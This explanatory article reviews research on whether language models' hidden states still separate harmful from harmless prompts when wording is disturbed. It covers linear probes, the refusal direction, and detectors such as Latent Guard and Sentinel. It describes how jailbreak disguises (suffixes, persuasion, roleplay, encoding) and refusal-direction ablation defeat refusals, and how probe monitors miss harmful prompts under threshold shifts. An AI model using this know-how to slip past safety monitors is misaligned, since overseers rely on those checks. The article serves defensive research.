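# Whether language models still separate harmful from harmless prompts when the wording is disturbed

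## What linear separability means and how it is measured

Two sets of points are linearly separable when a flat boundary can divide them, with all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and is called a hyperplane in a space of thousands of dimensions. Safety researchers apply this idea to the long lists of numbers that a large language model computes as it processes a prompt. In many chat models, the lists for harmful requests lie largely on one side of such a boundary and the lists for harmless requests on the other. A linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers and compares it with a cut-off, can then sort the two kinds of request before the model answers. Developers use these probes as monitors that need little compute, and interpretability researchers treat them as evidence about what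 a model represents.

Both uses assume that the separation survives changes in wording. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of what users type into language models contains typing errors or grammatical noise. Some users also disguise harmful requests on purpose. A human reader can usually understand a prompt despite either kind of change, but researchers disagree about whether the model's internal numbers still separate harmful from harmless prompts as reliably. Some hold that the internal distinction remains even when the model fails to refuse. Others have evidence that a disguise weakens the distinction, and a more sceptical group suspects that the probes were responding to vocabulary from the start. Much of the disagreement depends on what each experiment measured.

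### Hidden states and the positions where researchers read them

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes one vector of fixed length for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state, or activation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step from one layer to the next as

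h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attn(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

where l numbers the layer and t the token. The attention term brings in information from the token itself and from earlier ones. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron) is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Each layer adds its result to the sum of everything before it, and the literature calls this running sum the residual stream.

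Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). Gemma 2 9B, from Google, has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. Each token in a prompt has one vector at each layer, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces 640 vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, and an experimenter has to decide which of them stands for the prompt.

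In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state of an early word holds no information about the words that follow it. Most experiments therefore read hidden states near the end of the prompt. In chat models, the software wraps the user's text in a fixed template, which adds a few tokens after the text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the answer. The two standard positions are the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own text, and the last prompt token, which is the final template token before the model starts to answer. The hidden states at both positions can draw on the whole request, though Zhao and colleagues argue that the first mainly carries harmfulness and the second refusal.

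Other studies use different methods. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fed prompts to the models without a template and averaged the vectors at the last eight tokens. David and colleagues used the vector at the marker that closes the user's turn. Two experiments on the same model may therefore examine different vectors, so their results are not always comparable.

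### Drawing the boundary

The simplest way to find a boundary is to average. Let m₁ be the mean hidden state of the harmful training prompts, at one layer and one position, and m₀ the mean for the harmless ones. The difference-of-means direction is

r = m₁ − m₀

and the score of a new prompt with hidden state h is the dot product r·h, which grows as h moves from the harmless average towards the harmful one. When the hidden states come from the last instruction token, r is the harmfulness direction. The method involves no optimisation. It also ignores how the prompts scatter around their averages, which can matter: if harmless prompts already vary widely along r, for some reason unrelated to harm, the score will be noisy. Linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, corrects for this by giving less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class differ among themselves.

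A logistic probe learns its direction from the labels. It computes a score s = w·h + b, with one weight in w for each number in h and a single offset b, and turns the score into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, the usual default cut-off. With labels y of +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, training looks for the w and b that minimise

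½‖w‖² + C · Σ log(1 + exp(−y·s))

The sum runs over the training prompts and penalises scores on the wrong side of the boundary. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how much the errors count relative to that term. Before fitting, experimenters usually standardise each number in h by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.

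A support vector machine (SVM) has the same kind of score and a different penalty. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξ, subject to y·(w·h + b) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every training prompt

where ξ is the amount by which a prompt falls short of a safety margin around the boundary. With a moderate C the machine tolerates some errors. With an enormous C it tolerates practically none, and this turns it into a test of separability in the strict sense. Saglam and colleagues set C to 10¹⁰ and called two sets of hidden states separable only if the resulting classifier made no mistake at all.

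The choice between a logistic probe and an SVM rarely affects the result much. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained both on the same activations. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, their F1 scores never differed by more than 0.012 on any of twelve test sets. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged prompts that are actually unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts found. The choice of layer matters more. Ermellino and colleagues chose it by fitting a linear discriminant at every layer and comparing the results on 100 held-out validation prompts. They note that other work often chose the layer using the test data. Picking the best of several dozen layers on the test data inflates the reported score.

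### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made difference of means prominent in this field with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at each layer and each template token after the instruction. This gave them a set of candidate vectors, and they used another 32 prompts of each kind to select the one with the strongest effect on refusal.

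What set the work apart from ordinary probing was that it changed the activations and watched the model's behaviour. One intervention, directional ablation, removes the chosen direction. With r̂ for the vector r scaled to length one, every activation x becomes

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

at all layers and all tokens, so that the model can no longer represent anything along r̂. On 100 harmful test instructions, which the unaltered models refused almost without exception, refusal rates dropped. The other intervention, activation addition, replaces x by x + r at a single layer. The models then refused harmless requests too; one of them declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that the exercise could be dangerous. Removal stops refusal and addition produces it, and this pair of effects defines the refusal direction.

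A probe alone cannot provide that kind of evidence, because it may pick up a pattern the model never uses. Still, the experiment does not establish what the direction represents. The models refuse the harmful instructions and answer the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues described the result as an existence proof that relied on several heuristics to extract the direction, and warned that the result may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

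Later work found more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026) computed a separate vector for each of eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests that lack necessary information. The cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, varied widely from pair to pair. It was 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, but close to 0 for incomplete requests and harmless requests that were wrongly refused. Steering the model along any of the eleven vectors nonetheless raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of vector mostly affected the style of the refusal.

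### AUROC, and detection at a low false-alarm rate

Every probe produces a score for each prompt, and papers often summarize these scores in one of two ways. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change it.

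The other summary is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, or TPR at 1% FPR. The experimenter sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts score above it, then reports the share of harmful prompts that score above it. This is closer to how a deployed monitor is used, since it sees mostly harmless traffic. Even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The measure needs many harmless test prompts, because with only 100 the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

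A simple model relates AUROC to the TPR at 1% FPR. Suppose harmful and harmless scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful mean is higher by D. Tsatsos derives that AUROC is then Φ(D/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The threshold for 1% FPR is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the TPR at that threshold is Φ(D − 2.33).

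In one example, harmless scores have a mean of 0 and harmful scores have a mean of 4. The AUROC is 0.998, and with a threshold of 2.33 the probe catches 95% of harmful prompts. Disturbing the wording could lower the scores by 1.5, either for the harmful prompts alone or for both classes.

| Prompts | AUROC | Harmful caught, old threshold | Harmless flagged, old threshold | Harmful caught, new 1% threshold |
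|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.998 | 95% | 1% | 95% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1.5 | 0.96 | 57% | 1% | 57% |
| Both classes fall by 1.5 | 0.998 | 57% | under 0.01% | 95% |

With the old threshold, detection falls from 95% to 57% under both disturbances, so an operator who counts only missed attacks can't tell them apart. When the scores of both classes have moved together, a new threshold of 0.83 fully restores performance. This is called a threshold shift, in which the scores move enough to make the old threshold wrong but the order of the prompts stays largely intact. When only the harmful scores have moved, the classes overlap more than before. The same new threshold would again catch 95% of harmful prompts, but it would also flag about 20% of harmless ones.

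A monitor can get much worse while its AUROC changes little. In the example, a drop in AUROC from 0.998 to 0.96 goes with a loss of 38 percentage points in detection. David and colleagues measured a similar effect when they added an average of 3.3 character edits to each prompt. The AUROC of a probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, while its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The normal model predicts a TPR of about 87% from the second AUROC, so it is fairly accurate here. In their data, malicious prompts fell below the threshold more readily than benign ones rose above it, and a new threshold could not restore the original performance.

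A threshold set on one collection of prompts can also fail on another, even when the wording of both is undisturbed. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, but it caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another, depending on the model. AUROC also fell on the second benchmark, but by much less.

### Two questions in one phrase

Harmful and harmless prompts can "remain separable" after a disturbance in two senses: the old boundary still works, or some flat boundary still exists. A frozen probe tests the first. It is trained on clean prompts and applied to disturbed ones with nothing changed, including the averages and standard deviations used for standardising. A retrained probe tests the second, and is fitted on disturbed prompts and tested on further disturbed prompts. The frozen probe is relevant to an engineer with a monitor in service,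 while the retrained probe is needed to find out whether the model still represents the difference.

A frozen probe and a retrained probe can give different results because a probe responds only to movement along its own direction. In the earlier example, the classes lie 4 standard deviations apart. If they form two round clouds in the full activation space, a disturbance could leave the harmless cloud in place and swing the harmful one around it by 51 degrees, at the same distance. Along the old direction, the classes would then be 4 × cos 51°, or about 2.5, standard deviations apart. The frozen probe's AUROC would drop to 0.96, and it would catch 57% of harmful prompts at the old threshold, as in the table's second row. A retrained probe could turn with the harmful cloud and recover an AUROC of 0.998 and a catch rate of 95%. If the harmful cloud had instead moved straight toward the harmless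 one, retraining would not have helped. The frozen probe's score can be the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only that score has not shown that the model lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

Tsatsos ran both kinds of probe, but changed the model rather than the wording. Tsatsos trained a logistic probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to a successor that the developers had trained further on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Across the four model families, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. By the cosine rule, the unchanged probe should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a probe trained on the successor could find. It kept 88% to 98%, and its AUROC changed by about 0.01 at most. Part of the rotation was apparently in directions that the probe ignores, so the angle between two directions is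 a poor substitute for testing the probe.

If the experimenter misspells only the harmful prompts, a retrained probe can score well by detecting misspellings instead of harm, so the harmless prompts need the same treatment. If a retrained probe fails, the model may still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, because a linear probe at one layer misses information that the model encodes nonlinearly or spreads over several layers.

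### Why a perfect fit proves little

A linear classifier in a high-dimensional space can easily separate a modest number of points, whatever their labels mean. In d dimensions, it has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which are the d weights in w and the offset b. Each training prompt, represented by a point h, sets one equation, w·h + b = +1 or w·h + b = −1 depending on its label. With at most d + 1 prompts, there are no more equations than unknowns, and a solution exists as long as the points are in general position, meaning that there are no coincidences such as three points on one line. Every labelling of up to d + 1 such points is therefore separable, even if the labels are random. With d + 2 or more points, there are some labellings that no hyperplane can produce.

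These experiments commonly use 520 harmful and 520 harmless prompts. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, fitting a linear boundary to them means solving 1,040 equations with 4,097 unknowns, so a perfect boundary always exists, even if the labels are shuffled. With 8,194 points, twice the number of unknowns, a random labelling still has a 50% chance of being separable. Real hidden states are concentrated in a small part of the space. Saglam and colleagues found that often fewer than 10% of the possible directions account for nearly all the variation among texts on one subject. But the remaining variation is not zero, and a classifier that must fit its training set perfectly will use it.

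Saglam and colleagues tested whether abstracts from different scientific fields are linearly separable. They dropped economics and quantitative finance, where they had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, because such small sets become "trivially linearly separable". The remaining fields had between 14,560 and 20,000 abstracts each, enough to make perfect separation informative. Separation was not automatic at that size, since all fifteen pairs of fields were separable in Llama 3.1 8B but none were in GPT-2 Medium, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers.

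Smaller experiments need held-out prompts, which the probe has not seen in training, and how the experimenter chooses them affects the result. A random split leaves test prompts that closely resemble the training prompts in source and style. A stricter procedure removes a whole dataset from training and tests on it. David and colleagues tried both procedures with 29 datasets of clean prompts, before introducing typos. The AUROC was 0.998 with a random split and ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across five types of probe with whole datasets held out. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applies the stricter procedure to 13 benchmarks, scoring the malicious prompts of each against one shared pool of benign prompts.

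The gap between the two procedures arises because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. They reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from text lengths and position in the conversation alone, without any model.

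### The prompts

Four collections supply most of the harmful and harmless prompts. AdvBench contains 520 short, blunt instructions to do something harmful. It is usually paired with Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy, that Stanford researchers assembled in 2023 to train a chat model. The pairing is convenient, but it probably makes the prompts too easy to separate. The two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in harmfulness, and a probe that tells them apart may have learned any of these differences.

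XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe contrasts, which are hard to separate because many use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos held out each safe type together with its contrast so that a probe could not train on the test words. OR-Bench tests for the same weakness on a larger scale, and Tsatsos used 1,319 of its benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 of its toxic ones. The labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation procedure, so some disagreements between probe and label are about what counts as harm. Both benchmarks were built to catch models that refuse too much, but their harmless prompts also help catch probes that react to words.

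### Kinds of disturbance

The mildest changes are surface perturbations, which David and colleagues define as character edits that preserve the user's intent, including neighbouring-key typos, missing spaces, misplaced capitals and altered punctuation. A language model judged that the intent was preserved in 94.6% of the pairs of original and edited prompts. A typo is a bigger change for the model being tested than for a person, because the misspelled word becomes a different token or breaks into several unfamiliar pieces.

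Masking replaces words with a neutral marker to test whether the separation depends on a few telling words. Saglam and colleagues used it on the scientific abstracts, masking the rarest words first and then more common ones. Most pairs of fields stayed highly separable until the masking threshold reached 50% to 60%, while computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at 10%. These results are for subject matter, and harmfulness may depend on fewer words. Masking the one noun that makes a request dangerous can also leave a harmless sentence that is still labeled harmful, so a probe would be marked wrong for correctly classifying it as harmless.

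Encoding rewrites the whole text in a cipher or another system of characters. Hardly any of the original tokens survive, so the model can detect the harm only if it decodes at least part of the message. A probe's failure on encoded prompts is therefore ambiguous, because the model may not have decoded the request.

Rewording keeps ordinary language but changes the phrasing or the frame, for instance by placing the request inside a story or an argument. Prompts disguised this way can also differ from plain ones in length. In WildJailbreak, a large collection that Saglam and colleagues used for their safety experiments, plain harmful requests average 19 tokens and disguised ones 186. A probe trained on short prompts might misclassify the disguised ones because of their length alone. The collection also contains 78,710 harmless prompts in the same elaborate style, averaging 155 tokens, so experimenters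 can use them to check whether a probe responds to the harm or to the disguise.

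## The view that models still recognise harm when they fail to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request, its hidden states may have failed to register the harm, or they may have registered it without producing a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, notes that refusal rates cannot distinguish the two cases. The first calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a repair to whatever connects the harm signal to the refusal. The study tried to tell the cases apart with a transferred probe, but withdrew the test because it was defective.

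Supporters of this view think that when a model fails to refuse a disguised harmful request, it often still separates harmful from harmless requests, and the disguise mainly keeps that separation from leading to a refusal. "Recognise" here means only that the model's hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests. The main evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

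### Refusal without the closing tokens

Zhao and colleagues first gave each model harmful instructions from AdvBench, once in the normal chat template and once without the template's closing tokens, so that the input ended with the user's last word. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| Model | Refusals with closing tokens | Refusals without closing tokens |
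|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

The requests were identical in both conditions, so the closing tokens must contribute to refusal. The researchers hypothesised that a model encodes harmfulness by the time it reaches the last instruction token, then forms the refusal signal over the closing tokens that follow.

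Another possible explanation for the drop is that developers train chat models on complete templates, so a truncated one is unfamiliar and might weaken their safety training in general. All three models also still refused most of the requests, so refusal can't depend on the closing tokens alone. The result did give Zhao and colleagues a reason to examine the two positions separately.

### Where the misjudged prompts fall

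Models usually refuse harmful prompts and accept harmless ones, so separating harmfulness from refusal requires prompts that break this pattern. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options", a financial trading strategy. They then compared the hidden states of these misjudged prompts with those of refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones to see which were closer.

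For each layer and position, let μ₁ be the mean hidden state of the refused harmful prompts and μ₀ the mean for the accepted harmless ones. A prompt with hidden state h gets the score

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score assigns the prompt to the harmful cluster and a negative score to the harmless one. Writing out the cosines gives

s(h) = (h / ‖h‖) · (μ₁ / ‖μ₁‖ − μ₀ / ‖μ₀‖)

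The length of h does not affect the sign, so this rule is a linear classifier like those described earlier, with a flat boundary through the origin. Zhao and colleagues set the cut-off at zero but acknowledged that the best value may be different, because the clusters are probably fuzzy and overlapping.

At the last instruction token, the average score of the accepted harmful prompts fell on the harmful side across the layers in all three models, while the refused harmless prompts mostly fell on the harmless side. At the last prompt token the pattern reversed, and accepted harmful prompts grouped with the harmless ones and refused harmless prompts with the harmful ones. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. These results suggest that prompts are grouped by what the user asked for at the last instruction token, and by whether the model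 is about to refuse at the last prompt token.

The two positions are hard to compare cleanly because they used different sets of accepted harmful prompts. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and in JailbreakBench, a similar collection. The researchers therefore had to take many accepted examples from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 classes of unsafe request, some of which models often answer. For the last instruction token, they could also use prompts that a model accepted once the closing tokens were removed, many of which came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Those two collections also supplied the refused prompts that defined the harmful centre, so some of the closeness at the last instruction token may come from the prompts' shared source.

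A second analysis, on Llama 2, avoids this problem by computing both scores for the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues averaged s(h) over all layers at each position and called the averages the model's beliefs about harmfulness and about refusal. Refused harmless prompts had clearly negative harmfulness scores. Many of the accepted harmful prompts, now taken from SORRY-Bench, had positive harmfulness scores, but not all did.

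### The reply-inversion test

Clusters, like probe scores, may reflect a pattern that the model never uses, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They first added the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions. Llama 3 then refused up to 94% of the instructions, with the largest effect at layer 9, and it refused all of them when the refusal direction was added at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. The experiment shows that the harmfulness direction can influence refusal, but it can't show that the two directions represent different things, since both produced the same behaviour.

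The reply-inversion test gives the model a task in which harmfulness and refusal should lead to opposite answers. It works as follows.

1. The experimenter puts an instruction into the sentence "User wants to …" and adds the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. For a harmless instruction, such as making a cake, the model answers "No".
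3. The experimenter adds the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of the tokens before the question. If the direction represents harm, the answer should change to "Certainly".
4. The experimenter repeats the test with the refusal direction. If that direction only pushes the model towards words of refusal, the answer should stay "No".

Qwen2 behaved as predicted, and Llama 3 gave consistent results. The test also worked in reverse. When the instruction was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the refusal direction produces "No" even when the user wants to make a bomb. This makes more sense if the refusal direction simply makes negative replies more likely than if "No" is a judgement that bomb-making is harmless.

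This is causal evidence because only one vector changes while the prompt stays fixed, so the change in the answer must come from that vector. The two directions also moved the answer in opposite ways. If they were a stronger and a weaker version of the same signal, both should have moved it the same way, so this result counts against that idea.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the two conditions differ in where the direction was applied as well as in which direction was used. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to every input token, including the closing ones, because it had almost no effect on the instruction alone. They also counted "No" as a refusal token, though a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The test shows only that an added vector can change an explicit answer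 about harm, not whether the harm signal that a disguised prompt naturally produces influences the reply.

The harmfulness direction also varied with the kind of harm. For Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. Subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence from prompts in that category changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in only 32%, and subtracting an average over all categories did so in 52%. A detector built from a narrow set of harms may therefore miss others, which limits the detector that Zhao and colleagues later built.

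### Disguised prompts and the Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, averages the harmfulness score over all layers at the last instruction token and flags any prompt whose average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to set the two centres. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

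They tested three kinds of disguise. The first appends a string of tokens chosen by an optimisation procedure, the second rephrases the request persuasively, and the third inserts the request into a longer template. For each model they kept only the disguised prompts that had succeeded against it, which is why the results for Llama Guard change from model to model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly.

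| Model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Refused harmless | Accepted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 0 | 76 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50 | 50 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91 | 65 | 100 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50 | 59.4 |
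| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100 | 75 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

The harmfulness signal persisted under the suffixes in all three models, even though the models had refused none of these prompts. It also persisted under the templates in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Latent Guard caught only about half of the template prompts that Qwen2 failed to refuse. Persuasion weakened the signal most, and some persuasive prompts had harmfulness scores that were, on average, on the harmless side. Latent Guard missed between 25% and 58% of persuasive prompts, while Llama Guard missed at least 82%.

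The last column covers undisguised SORRY-Bench prompts that the model answered. It is the most direct test of the view for plainly worded requests, and it gives mixed support. Almost all of these prompts had a positive harmfulness score in Llama 2, but more than four in ten did not in the two newer models, Qwen2 and Llama 3. The signal in the newer models still carries some information, since Latent Guard wrongly flagged only 8.4% of the refused harmless prompts for Qwen2 and 21.5% for Llama 3. But the claim that the model registers the harm and fails to act on it fits only a little over half of their failures.

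The signal also held up best under disguises that kept the original wording. Suffixes and templates add text around the request and leave it intact, while persuasion rewrites it. A model that recognises harm despite the added text would show this pattern, but so would a detector that responds mainly to alarming vocabulary.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a similar division in newer models. They computed the harmfulness and refusal directions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and measured successful disguised prompts along both. In a late layer of Llama, prompts that asked the model to play a persona kept a strong harmfulness signal but lost the refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. Rewritten requests lost the harmfulness signal but still scored high on the refusal direction, even though the model had answered them. Requests hidden in computer code lost both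 signals. The choice of layer also matters, because Llama's two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated clearly only in the late layers, from about layer 20.

Results from one copy of a model may not hold even for a closely related model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 150 small models that differed in their data or random seeds. The jailbreak template that worked best against one model remained the best in only 27% of comparisons with a model from another pretraining run on the same data. They measured the models' replies, not their hidden states, but their result is a reason to be cautious about ranking disguises using only three models.

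Latent Guard did worse on harmful text from different sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the versions for Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught 31.7% and 34.0% of unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7%, but it also flagged 64.7% of the safe ones. This makes the Llama 2 version's high detection rates in the table less impressive, since a detector that tends to label messages harmful will catch most attacks.

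On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version of the detector caught between 20% and 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. It caught between 83% and 95% after Zhao and colleagues added a few examples from the relevant categories to the harmful cluster, such as 50 for sexual content. The hidden states therefore contained information that the original centres did not capture. This supports the view, because the frozen detector's low scores were poor evidence that the model did not represent the harm, although they were a good reason not to deploy that detector.

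### The recognition–enforcement gap

Liu, He and colleagues described the same pattern as a "recognition–enforcement gap" in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They argue that the middle layers encode signals of harm, but that later layers weaken or override them because training also taught the model to follow instructions and complete tasks. They studied seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Qwen3.

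They trained a separate probe on each layer's hidden state for the final input token. The probes were small neural networks with 100 hidden units, so their success does not show that harmful and harmless texts are linearly separable in the hidden states. The harmful training examples were 1,000 sexually explicit texts, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of home life written by an OpenAI model.

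The researchers then added sixteen kinds of short phrase to harmful prompts, for example to present the content as fiction or to change the tone, and measured how many prompts were still detected as harmful at each layer. Detection was not reliable at any layer for all sixteen kinds. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, phrases placed before the prompt left detection high in the early layers but reduced it sharply in the deeper ones. Phrases placed after the prompt mostly affected detection in the middle layers.

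The clearest evidence for a gap between recognising harm and refusing it is that semantic disguises reduced the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of the mid-layer probes by only 6%. If the disguises had mainly erased the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, probe performance should have fallen about as much as refusals did. Liu and colleagues found the strongest separation between the two kinds of prompt roughly 50% to 70% of the way through the models' layers.

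Liu and colleagues also measured how far disguised prompts moved in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts with an added opening phrase had an average cosine distance of 0.09 from the original harmful prompt and 0.28 from a matched benign one. They interpret the smaller distance as a sign that the harmful meaning persists. However, the disguised prompt contains nearly all the words of the original, which alone could keep the two close.

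Because different layers missed different disguises, Liu and colleagues combined several layers in a detector called Sentinel. They chose layers whose probes performed well individually and responded differently to the disguises. For Llama 3.1 8B these were layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20, and for Qwen3 8B layers 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28 and 32. Sentinel's average accuracy across four test sets ranged from 90.5% to 93.7% for the six models with up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 58.3% for Llama Guard 3 8B. On a separate set of prompts containing attempts to override a model's instructions, Sentinel reached 91.2%, and the best of three other detectors that use model internals reached 71.8%.

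These averages hide Sentinel's poor performance on Labelled, one of the four test sets. Labelled mixes toxic and neutral texts from several sources, and about 84% of its texts are toxic, so a detector that flagged everything would be about 84% accurate. Sentinel's accuracy was between 83.7% and 84.5%, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged more than 90% of the neutral texts for every model. Its AUROC in the main results was only 0.60 to 0.78, and at a 1% false positive rate it caught between 5% and 26% of the toxic texts.

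The choice of harmless training examples probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues describe the home scenes as structurally matched controls that reduce superficial differences in vocabulary. But the model that wrote them was told to write sentences of at most 20 words conveying "warmth, comfort, or happiness". Probes trained on such sentences and on explicit sexual content could learn to separate cosy domestic scenes from everything else, and would then classify tweets and ordinary questions as harmful. In Qwen3 4B, the probes already separated the training classes well at the first layer, where the model has had little opportunity to combine words into a larger meaning. Differences in vocabulary would also produce this result.

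The 6% figure has the same problem. A probe that flags almost anything other than a home scene will still flag a harmful prompt after a phrase is added, whether or not the model still encodes the harm.

### When harmless prompts carry the same disguise

Zhao and colleagues face a related objection because they defined their cluster centres on undisguised prompts. A template may add roughly the same vector u to the hidden state of any request placed inside it. If u points towards the harmful centre, every prompt in that template gets a higher score, including harmless ones. If u points the other way, the result is a threshold shift, and harmful prompts can receive negative scores. Even a 100% detection rate on disguised harmful prompts could therefore reflect the first effect, and a low rate the second. Ruling out either effect requires testing harmless prompts in the same disguise, which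 the comparison with Llama Guard did not include.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, made this comparison for roleplay. They wrote a benign counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, and placed both in the same roleplay text. Let r be the difference between the harmful and benign averages without roleplay, and δ the difference with it. Their measure of how much of the distinction remains is

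ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A ρ near 1 means the difference along the original direction is as large as before, and a ρ near 0 means little of it is left. If roleplay adds the same u to both averages, u cancels in δ and ρ does not change.

The measure ρ was computed separately over the tokens of the request and over the template tokens that introduce the answer. Across two benchmarks, three model families and four roleplay texts, the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts remained strong at the request tokens even when the model stopped refusing, but shrank at the template tokens. Where the data allowed a comparison, the distinction at the template tokens was weaker for requests the model no longer refused than for those it still refused.

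This is better evidence for the view than the results from Latent Guard, because neither the topic nor the presence of a disguise can account for the difference. However, ρ compares only averages, so it does not measure separability. Roleplay also leaves the request visible in its original words, which makes it one of the disguises most favourable to the view. The result may not extend to rewritten or encoded requests, where others have found that the distinction itself weakens.

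### A readable signal and a used one

Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the model uses the features their probes detect, and in one case in their data it apparently did not. They asked each model to rate the safety of prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts for image generators. Qwen2.5 7B rated only 13% of the harmful prompts as unsafe, but Sentinel flagged 76% of them from the same model's hidden states. The reply-inversion test treats a model's answer to a question about harm as evidence of what the model represents. By that standard, Qwen2.5 did not recognise most of these prompts as harmful.

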